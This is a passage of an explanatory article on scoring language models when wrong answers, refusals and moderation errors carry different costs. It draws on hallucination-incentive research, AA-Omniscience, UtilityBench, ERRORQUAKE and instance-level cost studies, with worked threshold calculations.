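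Perplexity is still a reasonable target for training. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model with the lowest expected perplexity is the one whose probabilities are exactly right for every token, including the decisive one. But perplexity can mislead a buyer choosing between two imperfect models, because the model with the lower perplexity may be better at common phrases and worse at diagnoses. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing the decisive word separately. It can compare the probabilities each model gives to "malignant" and "benign" in reports where the answer is known, treat the result as a yes-or-no decision, and assign costs to a missed cancer and an unnecessary treatment.

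## Factual questions on which a wrong answer is worse than none

A chatbot can answer a factual question or say that it doesn't know. If answering counts as acting, a false positive is a wrong answer, and a false negative is an "I don't know" to a question that the model would have got right. False negatives were the more expensive error for the bank, but here false positives are usually worse, because the user may believe a wrong answer and act on it, whereas after an "I don't know" they can look elsewhere.

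Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none expressed uncertainty. Such errors arise partly from how models first learn to predict text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that under simplified assumptions a model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Later training can reduce these errors, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

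Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. The expected score of a guess is the chance that it is right, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining even when that chance is one in a million. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to choose the ones that never decline.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get a 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors can get a 5 or 6. Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, but a model can get a perfect score of zero on that measure by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

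### How sure a model should be before it answers

School exams sometimes discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero, the score for declining, when

p > L/(1 + L).

The bank's formula for the threshold, C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), also applies here. A wrong answer loses L points, so C_FP is L. Declining a question that the model would have got right forfeits 1 point, so C_FN is 1, and the threshold is L/(L + 1). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

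A tester can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1, declining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, the model should answer when p is above t. Setting t to L/(1 + L) makes the two schemes equivalent, because subtracting t from every partial-credit score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores in the negative scheme. Kalai and colleagues find partial credit easier to explain. If declining earns 75% of the marks, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

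Neither scheme determines what L should be. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the gaps. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%. If a test doesn't disclose its penalty for wrong answers, a model can score lower than it could have because its threshold suits a different penalty, even if its estimates of how likely each answer is to be right are exact.

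Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the prompt includes an instruction to abstain when the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess. Ordinary benchmark questions have a closed rubric, which the model doesn't see. Testers can use an open rubric to measure both how much a model knows and how well it adjusts to the stakes.

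### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, and GPT-4.1 marked each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. The unaided scores are averages over the two attempts.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model is given its own two answers and checks whether they agree. If they do, it returns the first, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". They ran the whole experiment with the scoring rule hidden, then again with the rule in the prompt, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These are the average scores per question for the two lower penalties.

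| Model | Hidden rule, penalty 0 (accuracy) | Hidden rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, penalty 0 (accuracy) | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
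| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With the rule hidden, the check lowers every model's accuracy, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. But a score at penalty 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the table implies that Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. Judged by accuracy alone, the check would be rejected even though it removes two thirds of Gemini's wrong answers. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong ones avoided gives the penalty at which the check starts to improve the score. This is about 0.5 for Gemini and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the others, so using the check makes sense even if a wrong answer does only somewhat more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

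When the prompt states the scoring rule, the check raises every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the check works differently there. A model told to guess gains nothing by declining, so Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead, which was unlikely to reduce accuracy. Still, a system needs some information about the stakes to choose between picking an answer and declining, and an open rubric provides it.

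The ranking changes too. Claude Opus 4.5 is last by accuracy, at 0.37, but with a hidden penalty of 1 it is second, at 0.07, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.05 and Grok 4 at 0.02. The scores imply that Opus answered 30% of the questions wrongly and declined 33%, while GPT-5 got 44% wrong and declined 7%, and Grok got 47% wrong and declined 4%. Given these shares, Opus overtakes Grok at a penalty of about 0.7 and GPT-5 at about 0.9. Gemini stays first at any penalty because it has the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones.

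This reversal is a good illustration but a poor basis for choosing between these models. The gap of 0.02 between Opus and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, even on 4,326 questions. Kalai and colleagues say that they used default settings and did not equalise the models' running costs, so the experiment is not a controlled comparison of the four models.

When the prompt states the penalty of 1 for an error, Opus falls back to last place, scoring 0.14 against 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.22 for Grok. All the models improve, but Grok gains 0.20 and Opus only 0.07. Much of Opus's advantage under the hidden rule came from its tendency to abstain by default, and the other models became more cautious once the prompt stated the penalty.

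That reluctance also explains why Opus's accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt tells it to guess. It had declined 33 of every hundred questions, and if its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9 of those 33 right, or 27%, by guessing. Declining them was sensible at a penalty of 1, which calls for 50% confidence, but it lowered Opus's score on a plain accuracy test by about a fifth. The last column of the table is relevant for a buyer who can put the penalty in the prompt. The hidden-rule scores are a better guide if users will type questions without stating the penalty.

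At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. With one exception, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they still gave too many wrong answers.

Having a model answer is better than having it stay silent only if the penalty for a wrong answer is lower than the model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the hidden-rule results, that ratio was about 2.5 for Gemini and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the other three models. The check raised it to about 7 for Gemini, 3 for GPT-5, 2.4 for Grok and 1.7 for Opus. So for a user who considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right answer is good, even Gemini with the check would have done more harm than good on these questions.

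Kalai and colleagues found a starker reversal between two smaller OpenAI models. (Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI.)

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, hidden rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, hidden rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is 56 points higher. The break-even penalty is 4.6/56, or about 0.08, so o4-mini is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. When the prompt tells both models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, which suggests that o4-mini led because it guessed more, not because it knew more. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05, which is far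 better than o4-mini's −0.56 but still slightly worse than the 0 it would get by never answering.

### A benchmark that subtracts for errors

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark in current use from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, penalises wrong answers. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), for the argument that existing benchmarks reward guessing. In the article that launched the benchmark, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company limits this argument to factual knowledge. It accepts that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as programming, where a user can test the result.

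The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered them from authoritative sources, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour models from the same family. Models answer without web search or other tools. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, the score is

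100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and a partially correct answer scores the same as no answer. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

Two other measures accompany the score. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all, i/(p + i + a). The score, in percentage points, equals accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

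At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to 0.5 in a future version. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies and hallucination rates that they and the launch article report.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 0.5 |
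|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 14 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | 5 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.8, and Haiku scores clearly lower at 0.5. Which model looks more reliable therefore depends on the penalty, and Jackson and colleagues chose theirs to match the reward for a right answer rather than deriving it from the harm that wrong answers cause.

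They want a lower penalty because a model that declined every question would score zero and come fourth out of the 36 they tested. They describe this as a limitation of the metric and note that no real model came close to declining everything. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, declining every question is better than using 33 of those models, just as blocking every payment was better than using the bank's model A. A tester should lower the penalty if 1 overstates the harm of a wrong answer, not because a model that always declines ranks too high.

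Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses a revised set of 3,000 questions that leaves out many that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch. These were the leaders at the start of November 2026. "Max", "xhigh" and "high" are settings for how much effort a model puts into an answer.

| Rank | Accuracy | Net score (penalty 1) | Lowest hallucination rate |
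|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Command A+, 14% |

The model with the best net score, Gemini 4 Carbon, is not among the top three for accuracy. Its net score and hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong. The two would tie at a penalty of slightly more than 0.5, where a wrong answer loses a little over half the credit that a right answer earns. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130. But caution alone isn't enough for a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't in the top three overall, and a model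 that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but also a net score of zero.

A new version of a model can be more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a record accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the benchmark's earlier question set, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, the newer version gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two scored the same. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good should prefer the older version for questions like these.

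The company's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the net score. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This gives some credit for declining, as Kalai and colleagues want the main leaderboards to do, but the combination doesn't correspond to any fixed penalty for wrong answers. A model can even lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and 25% wrong, and declines 5%. These two components add 7.83 points to its index. If it then correctly answers a fifth of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 71%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 83% to 86%, because its wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The contribution to the index falls to 7.79 points,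 while the net score rises by one point.

Overall scores can also hide differences between subjects. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. A hospital and a law firm might therefore have chosen different models even if they weighed errors the same way.

### Objections to a stated penalty

People who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how much a wrong answer would harm them. A model might do well when the prompt states a penalty and still guess freely when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which hide the penalty, are closer to real use. They argue for open ones because a hidden penalty forces the model to guess what the tester had in mind, whereas a model that adapts to a range of stated penalties has shown that its caution can be controlled. That control is valuable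 to a company that can write a penalty into its product's standing instructions. For a general chatbot, testers also need the results under hidden rules, and the fall of Claude Opus 4.5 from second place to last shows that one set of results can't replace the other.

A single penalty also can't fit every question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a lift's capacity limit. Inventing a limit does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, and overstating the limit on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They recommend testing at several penalties, which shows how a model behaves at different stakes but not whether it can recognise the stakes itself. A closed-rubric test with a separate penalty for each question could measure that, but they note that the different harms are hard to assess.

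The division into right, wrong and declined also leaves out answers that express doubt. The grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues use include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, to which the correct answer is Carl Ginet. Their sample response says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader is supposed to count this as not attempted, so it gets the same score as a blank, although the two names would help someone with a search engine find the answer.

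Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like future tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". A test could ask the model for a probability and apply a proper scoring rule, as *ConfidenceBench* does with the Brier score. That rewards accurate probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether to show the answer at all. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to label it. The same "I would guess" can save one person a search and mislead another, so a test of hedged answers would need to measure what readers do with them.

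## Errors that differ in severity from one item to the next

A test that subtracts the same amount for every wrong answer treats a wrong drug dose and a wrong film title as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own cost for a wrong answer. Half of the questions have answers that a tester can check, and come from 17 public datasets in fields such as medicine, law, programming and general knowledge. A model should refuse to answer the other half, for example because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. These questions come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which collected them from 20 datasets.

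The payoffs are as follows, where L is the cost set for that question.

| Response | Question with an answer | Question to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −2 | +1 |

The −2 stands for the trouble a needless refusal causes, such as a call to customer support. Lei and colleagues call the size of this penalty C_R and let testers change it. Requesting missing details or correcting a false premise counts as a refusal.

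### How each question gets its cost

Nobody has records of the harm done by wrong answers to these questions, so Lei and colleagues compared the questions using Best–Worst Scaling. A judge sees four questions, A to D, and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. If the judge picks A as the most harmful and D as the least, those two picks settle the order of every pair except B and C, or five of the six pairs.

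Kiritchenko and Mohammad (*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, 2017) compared the two methods by having people judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were. When people rated the same term twice on a nine-point scale, their ratings differed 37% of the time. Best–Worst Scaling needed three judgments per term to rank the terms as consistently as the rating scale did with ten.

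For UtilityBench, language models compared 18,750 groups of four questions, with each question appearing in about five groups. Their instructions were to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer. Two models judged each group, and up to three more judged it if the first two disagreed.

A Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning comparisons into a scale, then gave each question a score η. The scores are chosen so that the odds of judges finding question i more harmful than question j are as close as possible to e^(η_i − η_j). The cost of a wrong answer is

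L_i = 2 × e^(η_i − median η).

The median question therefore has a cost of 2. A question that judges would rank above it nine times in ten has odds of 9:1 and a cost of 18. The costs range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.12.

The picks are better evidence for the order of these costs than for their ratios. If one error loses someone $10.01 and another loses $10, every careful judge will pick the first as worse, and the formula will put the two far apart although the harms are nearly equal. Lei and colleagues also chose the cost of 2 for the median question, based on psychological research in which people gave losses about twice the weight of equal gains.

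The models' order agrees fairly well with human opinion. Twenty-five master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and the rank correlation between their order and the models' was 0.71, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The agreement comes partly from how both groups ranked questions within the same source, and not only from both putting medicine above trivia. When Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, the correlation never reached 0.71. But the students had to imagine the harm, as the models did, so the agreement doesn't show that either order matches what happens to real users.

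### How sure a model should be at different stakes

Suppose a question has an answer and the model has a probability p of getting it right. The expected payoff from answering is p − (1 − p)L, as under a uniform penalty, but refusing now pays −C_R instead of 0. Answering is at least as good when

p ≥ (L − C_R)/(1 + L).

One question in the benchmark describes two cocktails and asks what kind of drink they have in common. A wrong answer has a cost of 1.07, which puts the confidence threshold for answering below zero, so the model should answer no matter how unsure it is. A question about the legal definition of hearsay has a cost of 4.77 and a threshold of 48%. The judges' picks gave a cost of 14.56 to a question about treating a tremor, and at that cost the threshold would be 81%.

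The median cost of a wrong answer equals the cost of a needless refusal, so a model loses nothing by guessing on any answerable question at or below the median. Adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 3 puts the payoffs on the same scale as the earlier tests, in which declining scores 0 and a right answer scores 1. The penalty for a wrong answer is then (L − 2)/3, which is zero at the median cost and 1.04 at the mean, almost the same as the penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience.

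The rule assumes that the model knows the question has an answer. If there is only a probability q that it has one, even a model that would certainly get it right in that case should refuse unless

q ≥ (1 + L)/(2 + L + C_R).

This is 41% for the cocktail question and 84% at a cost of 14.56. Recognising questions that have no answer is therefore a large part of what the benchmark measures.

### From payoffs to UtilityAUC

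A model's average payoff shows how useful its responses were overall. Lei and colleagues also want to know whether the model is most confident in its most useful responses, so they calculate a score called UtilityAUC in four steps:

1. Replace all the model's responses with refusals. With half of the questions unanswerable and C_R at 2, the average payoff is −0.5.
2. Put the model's own responses back one at a time, starting with the one in which it was most confident. A right answer raises the total by 3, because it replaces a −2 with a +1. A wrong answer to an answerable question changes the total by 2 − L, and an answer to an unanswerable one lowers it by 1 + L. A refusal changes nothing.
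3. Plot the average payoff against the share of responses put back, and measure the area under the curve. Mistakes made with high confidence count for more because they lower more of the curve.
4. Rescale the area so that the worst possible result on these questions scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The main comparison of models doesn't use real confidence, because most companies don't reveal their models' internal probabilities. Every answer gets a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0, with ties averaged. The curve is then a straight line from −0.5 to the final average payoff U, which it reaches once all the answers are back, and flat from there on. If r is the share of questions that the model answers, the area is

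U − (r/2)(U + 0.5).

This version of the score can't show whether a model's confidence is a good guide to usefulness. It also favours models that answer fewer questions. Two models with an average payoff of 0.3 are equally useful to someone who sees all their responses, but if one answers 40% of the questions and the other 70%, their areas are 0.14 and 0.02. On a sample of 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues replaced the 1s and 0s with five models' stated confidence, which raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.07.

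### The most accurate model comes 14th

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. They instructed each model to answer only if the information was sufficient and the model was confident, and otherwise to reply "I cannot answer". The prompt didn't mention the costs. The table shows nine of the models, with their ranks among all 20 in brackets. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.

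| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Refusal accuracy | Average of the two | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% (10) | 91.9% (1) | 76.8% (2) | 0.823 (1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% (14) | 90.4% (2) | 75.5% (6) | 0.820 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% (2) | 86.6% (6) | 79.2% (1) | 0.813 (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% (3) | 81.9% (13) | 76.0% (4) | 0.779 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.7% (20) | 87.5% (5) | 71.1% (14) | 0.751 (10) |
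| GPT-5 | 60.8% (13) | 79.6% (14) | 70.2% (17) | 0.735 (13) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% (1) | 62.4% (19) | 68.7% (19) | 0.730 (14) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% (7) | 76.4% (17) | 71.2% (13) | 0.668 (19) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% (16) | 59.5% (20) | 59.6% (20) | 0.635 (20) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest accuracy on answerable questions but ranks 14th by UtilityAUC. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ranks first by UtilityAUC, although it is 13 percentage points less accurate on those questions. The published rates imply that Sol refused 3% of the answerable questions and got 22% wrong, while Gemini refused 23% and got 16% wrong. On the unanswerable half, Sol answered 38% of the questions and Gemini answered 8%.

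One severe error can outweigh several refusals. In the tremor question, a 51-year-old woman's hands shake, and the model is asked which of four drugs is best without being given a diagnosis. Sol chose propranolol and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini refused and gained 1. Gemini also refused the hearsay and cocktail questions, which Sol got right, and each refusal left it 3 points behind Sol. Gemini would have to refuse more than five such questions to lose the 15.56-point lead it gained on the tremor question.

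### Refusals explain more of the reversal than severity does

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap between accuracy and UtilityAUC to errors having different costs, but accuracy on answerable questions also leaves out half of the benchmark. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two halves includes the missing questions while still treating all errors as equally bad. This average ranks Sol 19th, at 68.7%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash second, at 76.8%, so most of the reversal appears even when all errors count equally. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation with UtilityAUC is 0.18 for accuracy on answerable questions and 0.88 for the average.

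One can also use the published rates to recalculate the ranking with the benchmark's own payoffs but a uniform cost of 5.12 per error. The correlation with the published order then rises to 0.95. The top three stay the same, and Sol is again 19th.

Sol ranks 19th at any uniform cost of 2 or more, but the separate costs raise it to 14th, above five other models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The average error of each of those five must therefore have cost more than Sol's. Lei and colleagues are still right that Sol loses more than Gemini through wrong answers in most fields, because Sol made about two and a half times as many errors. Sol fell behind because it answered too many questions that it should have refused, and the lower severity of its errors partly made up for this.

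A smaller share of unanswerable questions would help Sol. The 50% share is a design choice, and the share in real use probably differs between a search engine, a tax adviser and a children's tutor. If every error cost 5.12, Gemini 3.6 Flash would have the higher average payoff as long as more than about 9% of questions had no answer. If every error cost 2, that share would have to be more than 31%. A company choosing between these two models should therefore estimate what share of its users' questions have no answer before spending much time on how harmful each error would be.

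The penalty for a needless refusal, C_R, also affects the ranking. Lei and colleagues kept the models' responses fixed and varied C_R from 0 to 64. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, changed more at 8, and changed substantially from 16 onwards, as cautious models fell and Sol rose. If every error carried a penalty of 5.12, Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash would have the same average payoff at a C_R of about 10. A C_R that high might suit a service whose users cannot get help elsewhere.

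### Reasoning and prompts

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies, made four models much better at answering and worse at refusing. The table compares results with reasoning off and on. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a relative of Sol, "on" means the highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Refusal accuracy | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
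| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

The loss of refusals fits earlier work. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

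For Luna, accounting for severity does change whether reasoning appears to help. With reasoning, Luna got fewer answerable questions wrong (19% instead of 27%) but answered more of the unanswerable ones (37% instead of 21%), so it made more errors in total. If every error carried the same penalty, Luna's UtilityAUC would have fallen, whatever the size of that penalty, which would have led a buyer to turn reasoning off. The published score rose, so the average penalty for Luna's errors must have gone down.

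The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than reasoning did. When four models received only the questions, each answered more than 70% of them, and their scores were between 0.61 and 0.66. Telling them to answer only when confident raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.13. Lei and colleagues also tried telling the models to consider the real-world consequences of an error before deciding whether to answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher with this prompt than with the simpler instruction (0.749 against 0.727). The other three scored lower, and Qwen3.7 Plus and Luna did hardly better than with the questions alone.

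### Two wrong answers to the same question

UtilityBench sets one cost for each question, so every wrong answer to that question loses the same amount. But a medication dose that is off by 10% is usually less dangerous than one that is off by a factor of ten. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) rated each answer separately, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident invention, using 10,000 questions and 21 models whose weights are public.

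To summarise how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse, Wang borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. A model with a low b has relatively more severe errors among its worst ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but b was 0.66 for the first and 1.12 for the second. Over the range to which the formula was fitted, each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

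These results are less certain than the formula makes them look. Wang reports that, by human ratings, 85 pairs of models had similar error rates and clearly different values of b. But people rated only 15 of the models, which form 105 pairs, and only about 35 answers per model. Ratings by language models gave 31 such pairs out of 210. Merging the nine severity levels into five changed the ranking of models by b so much that its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.16. The study gives good reason to rate answers as well as questions, but its values of b aren't reliable enough to choose a model by.

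### Content moderation

When a website uses a language model to find harmful posts, a false alarm silences someone who did nothing wrong, and a miss exposes other users to a harmful post. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of error on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public datasets.

| Moderator | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 86.4% |
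| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% |

Hu calculates which of the open models has the lowest expected cost at different prevalences and cost ratios. It is Qwen2.5-32B in most cases, Gemma-2-9B when harmful posts are both common and costly to miss, and OLMo-2-7B when no more than about 5% of posts are harmful.

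OLMo is no longer the best choice if the website can also flag nothing. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 3. The total cost per thousand posts is then 174 for OLMo, 190 for Qwen and 150 for flagging nothing. At every prevalence and cost ratio where OLMo costs less than Qwen, flagging nothing costs less than OLMo. Gpt-4.1-mini, a commercial model that Hu included for reference, also dominates OLMo.

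These calculations give every missed post the same cost, whether it is a rude joke or a death threat. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive a cost for each item from information that many datasets already contain. For comments that several people have labelled, they start from the votes:

Δ = ln[(votes for "toxic" + 1)/(votes for "not toxic" + 1)].

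The sign of Δ gives the correct label, and its size is the cost of getting the label wrong. If ten people all call a comment toxic, the cost is ln 11, or 2.40. If they split six to four, it is ln(7/5), or 0.34. Doctors diagnose hypertension when blood pressure is above a threshold, and the cost is the reading's distance from that threshold. For photographs of plants that may be wild or cultivated, a language model rated its certainty on a seven-point scale, and the cost is the rating's distance from the midpoint.

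The score, called normalized excess cost, is the total cost of a model's errors divided by the cost of getting every item wrong. For example, if two models each make five errors on 100 comments, 80 with unanimous votes and 20 with six-to-four splits, both have an error rate of 5%. But the score is 0.8% for a model whose errors are all on split comments and 6.0% for one whose errors are all on unanimous comments.

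Real models differ much less than that. On 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier based on word counts had an error rate of 5.3% and an excess cost of 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that people also disagreed about. The other models' mistakes followed a similar pattern. Across the datasets, the rank correlation between excess cost and error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98, and Kang and Mussmann conclude that the new score doesn't rank methods differently. However, two models with different error rates can still have the same excess cost. RoBERTa, a small language model that Kang and Mussmann trained further on the comments, had an error rate of 4.7%, clearly lower than the word-count classifier's, but its excess cost was also 1.8%, so by this measure the extra training brought no benefit over counting words.

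Disagreement among labellers is also an imperfect measure of harm. Ten people may all agree that a mild insult breaks the rules but split over a threat written in slang. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, considers three factors when deciding which posts its human reviewers should see first: how much harm a post could lead to, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Labellers' votes are mainly evidence of how likely a post is to break the rules. Kang and Mussmann accept that agreement may not reflect importance and recommend using external measures, such as the effect on users or legal liability, where they exist. They also warn that labellers may disagree about a post because few of them belong to the group it attacks, in which case the formula would understate the harm of errors about that group.

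A single language model is a poor substitute for human votes. Kang and Mussmann compared costs based on a model's stated certainty with costs based on human votes and found rank correlations of 0.09 on 500 comments and 0.25 on 300 photographs of turkeys with possible injuries. The correlation in UtilityBench was much higher, at 0.71, but its judges compared the harm of errors across very different subjects, and the benchmark combined several models' picks.

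### Training on the costs

Giving more weight in training to items whose errors matter more had mixed results. When Kang and Mussmann multiplied each item's loss by its cost, the excess cost fell from 4.2% to 3.6% on the turkey photographs, rose from 10.4% to 11.1% on the plants, and hardly changed on the comments or the blood-pressure data. When they retrained the whole image model instead of only its last layer, weighting helped on the plants too, reducing the excess cost from 9.3% to 8.8%. Showing the model costly items more often, predicting Δ directly and adjusting the decision threshold also gave mixed results. Focal loss reduces the weight of items that are already easy for the model, and these were mostly the costly ones. At its stronger settings, the excess cost rose above 80% on all four real datasets.

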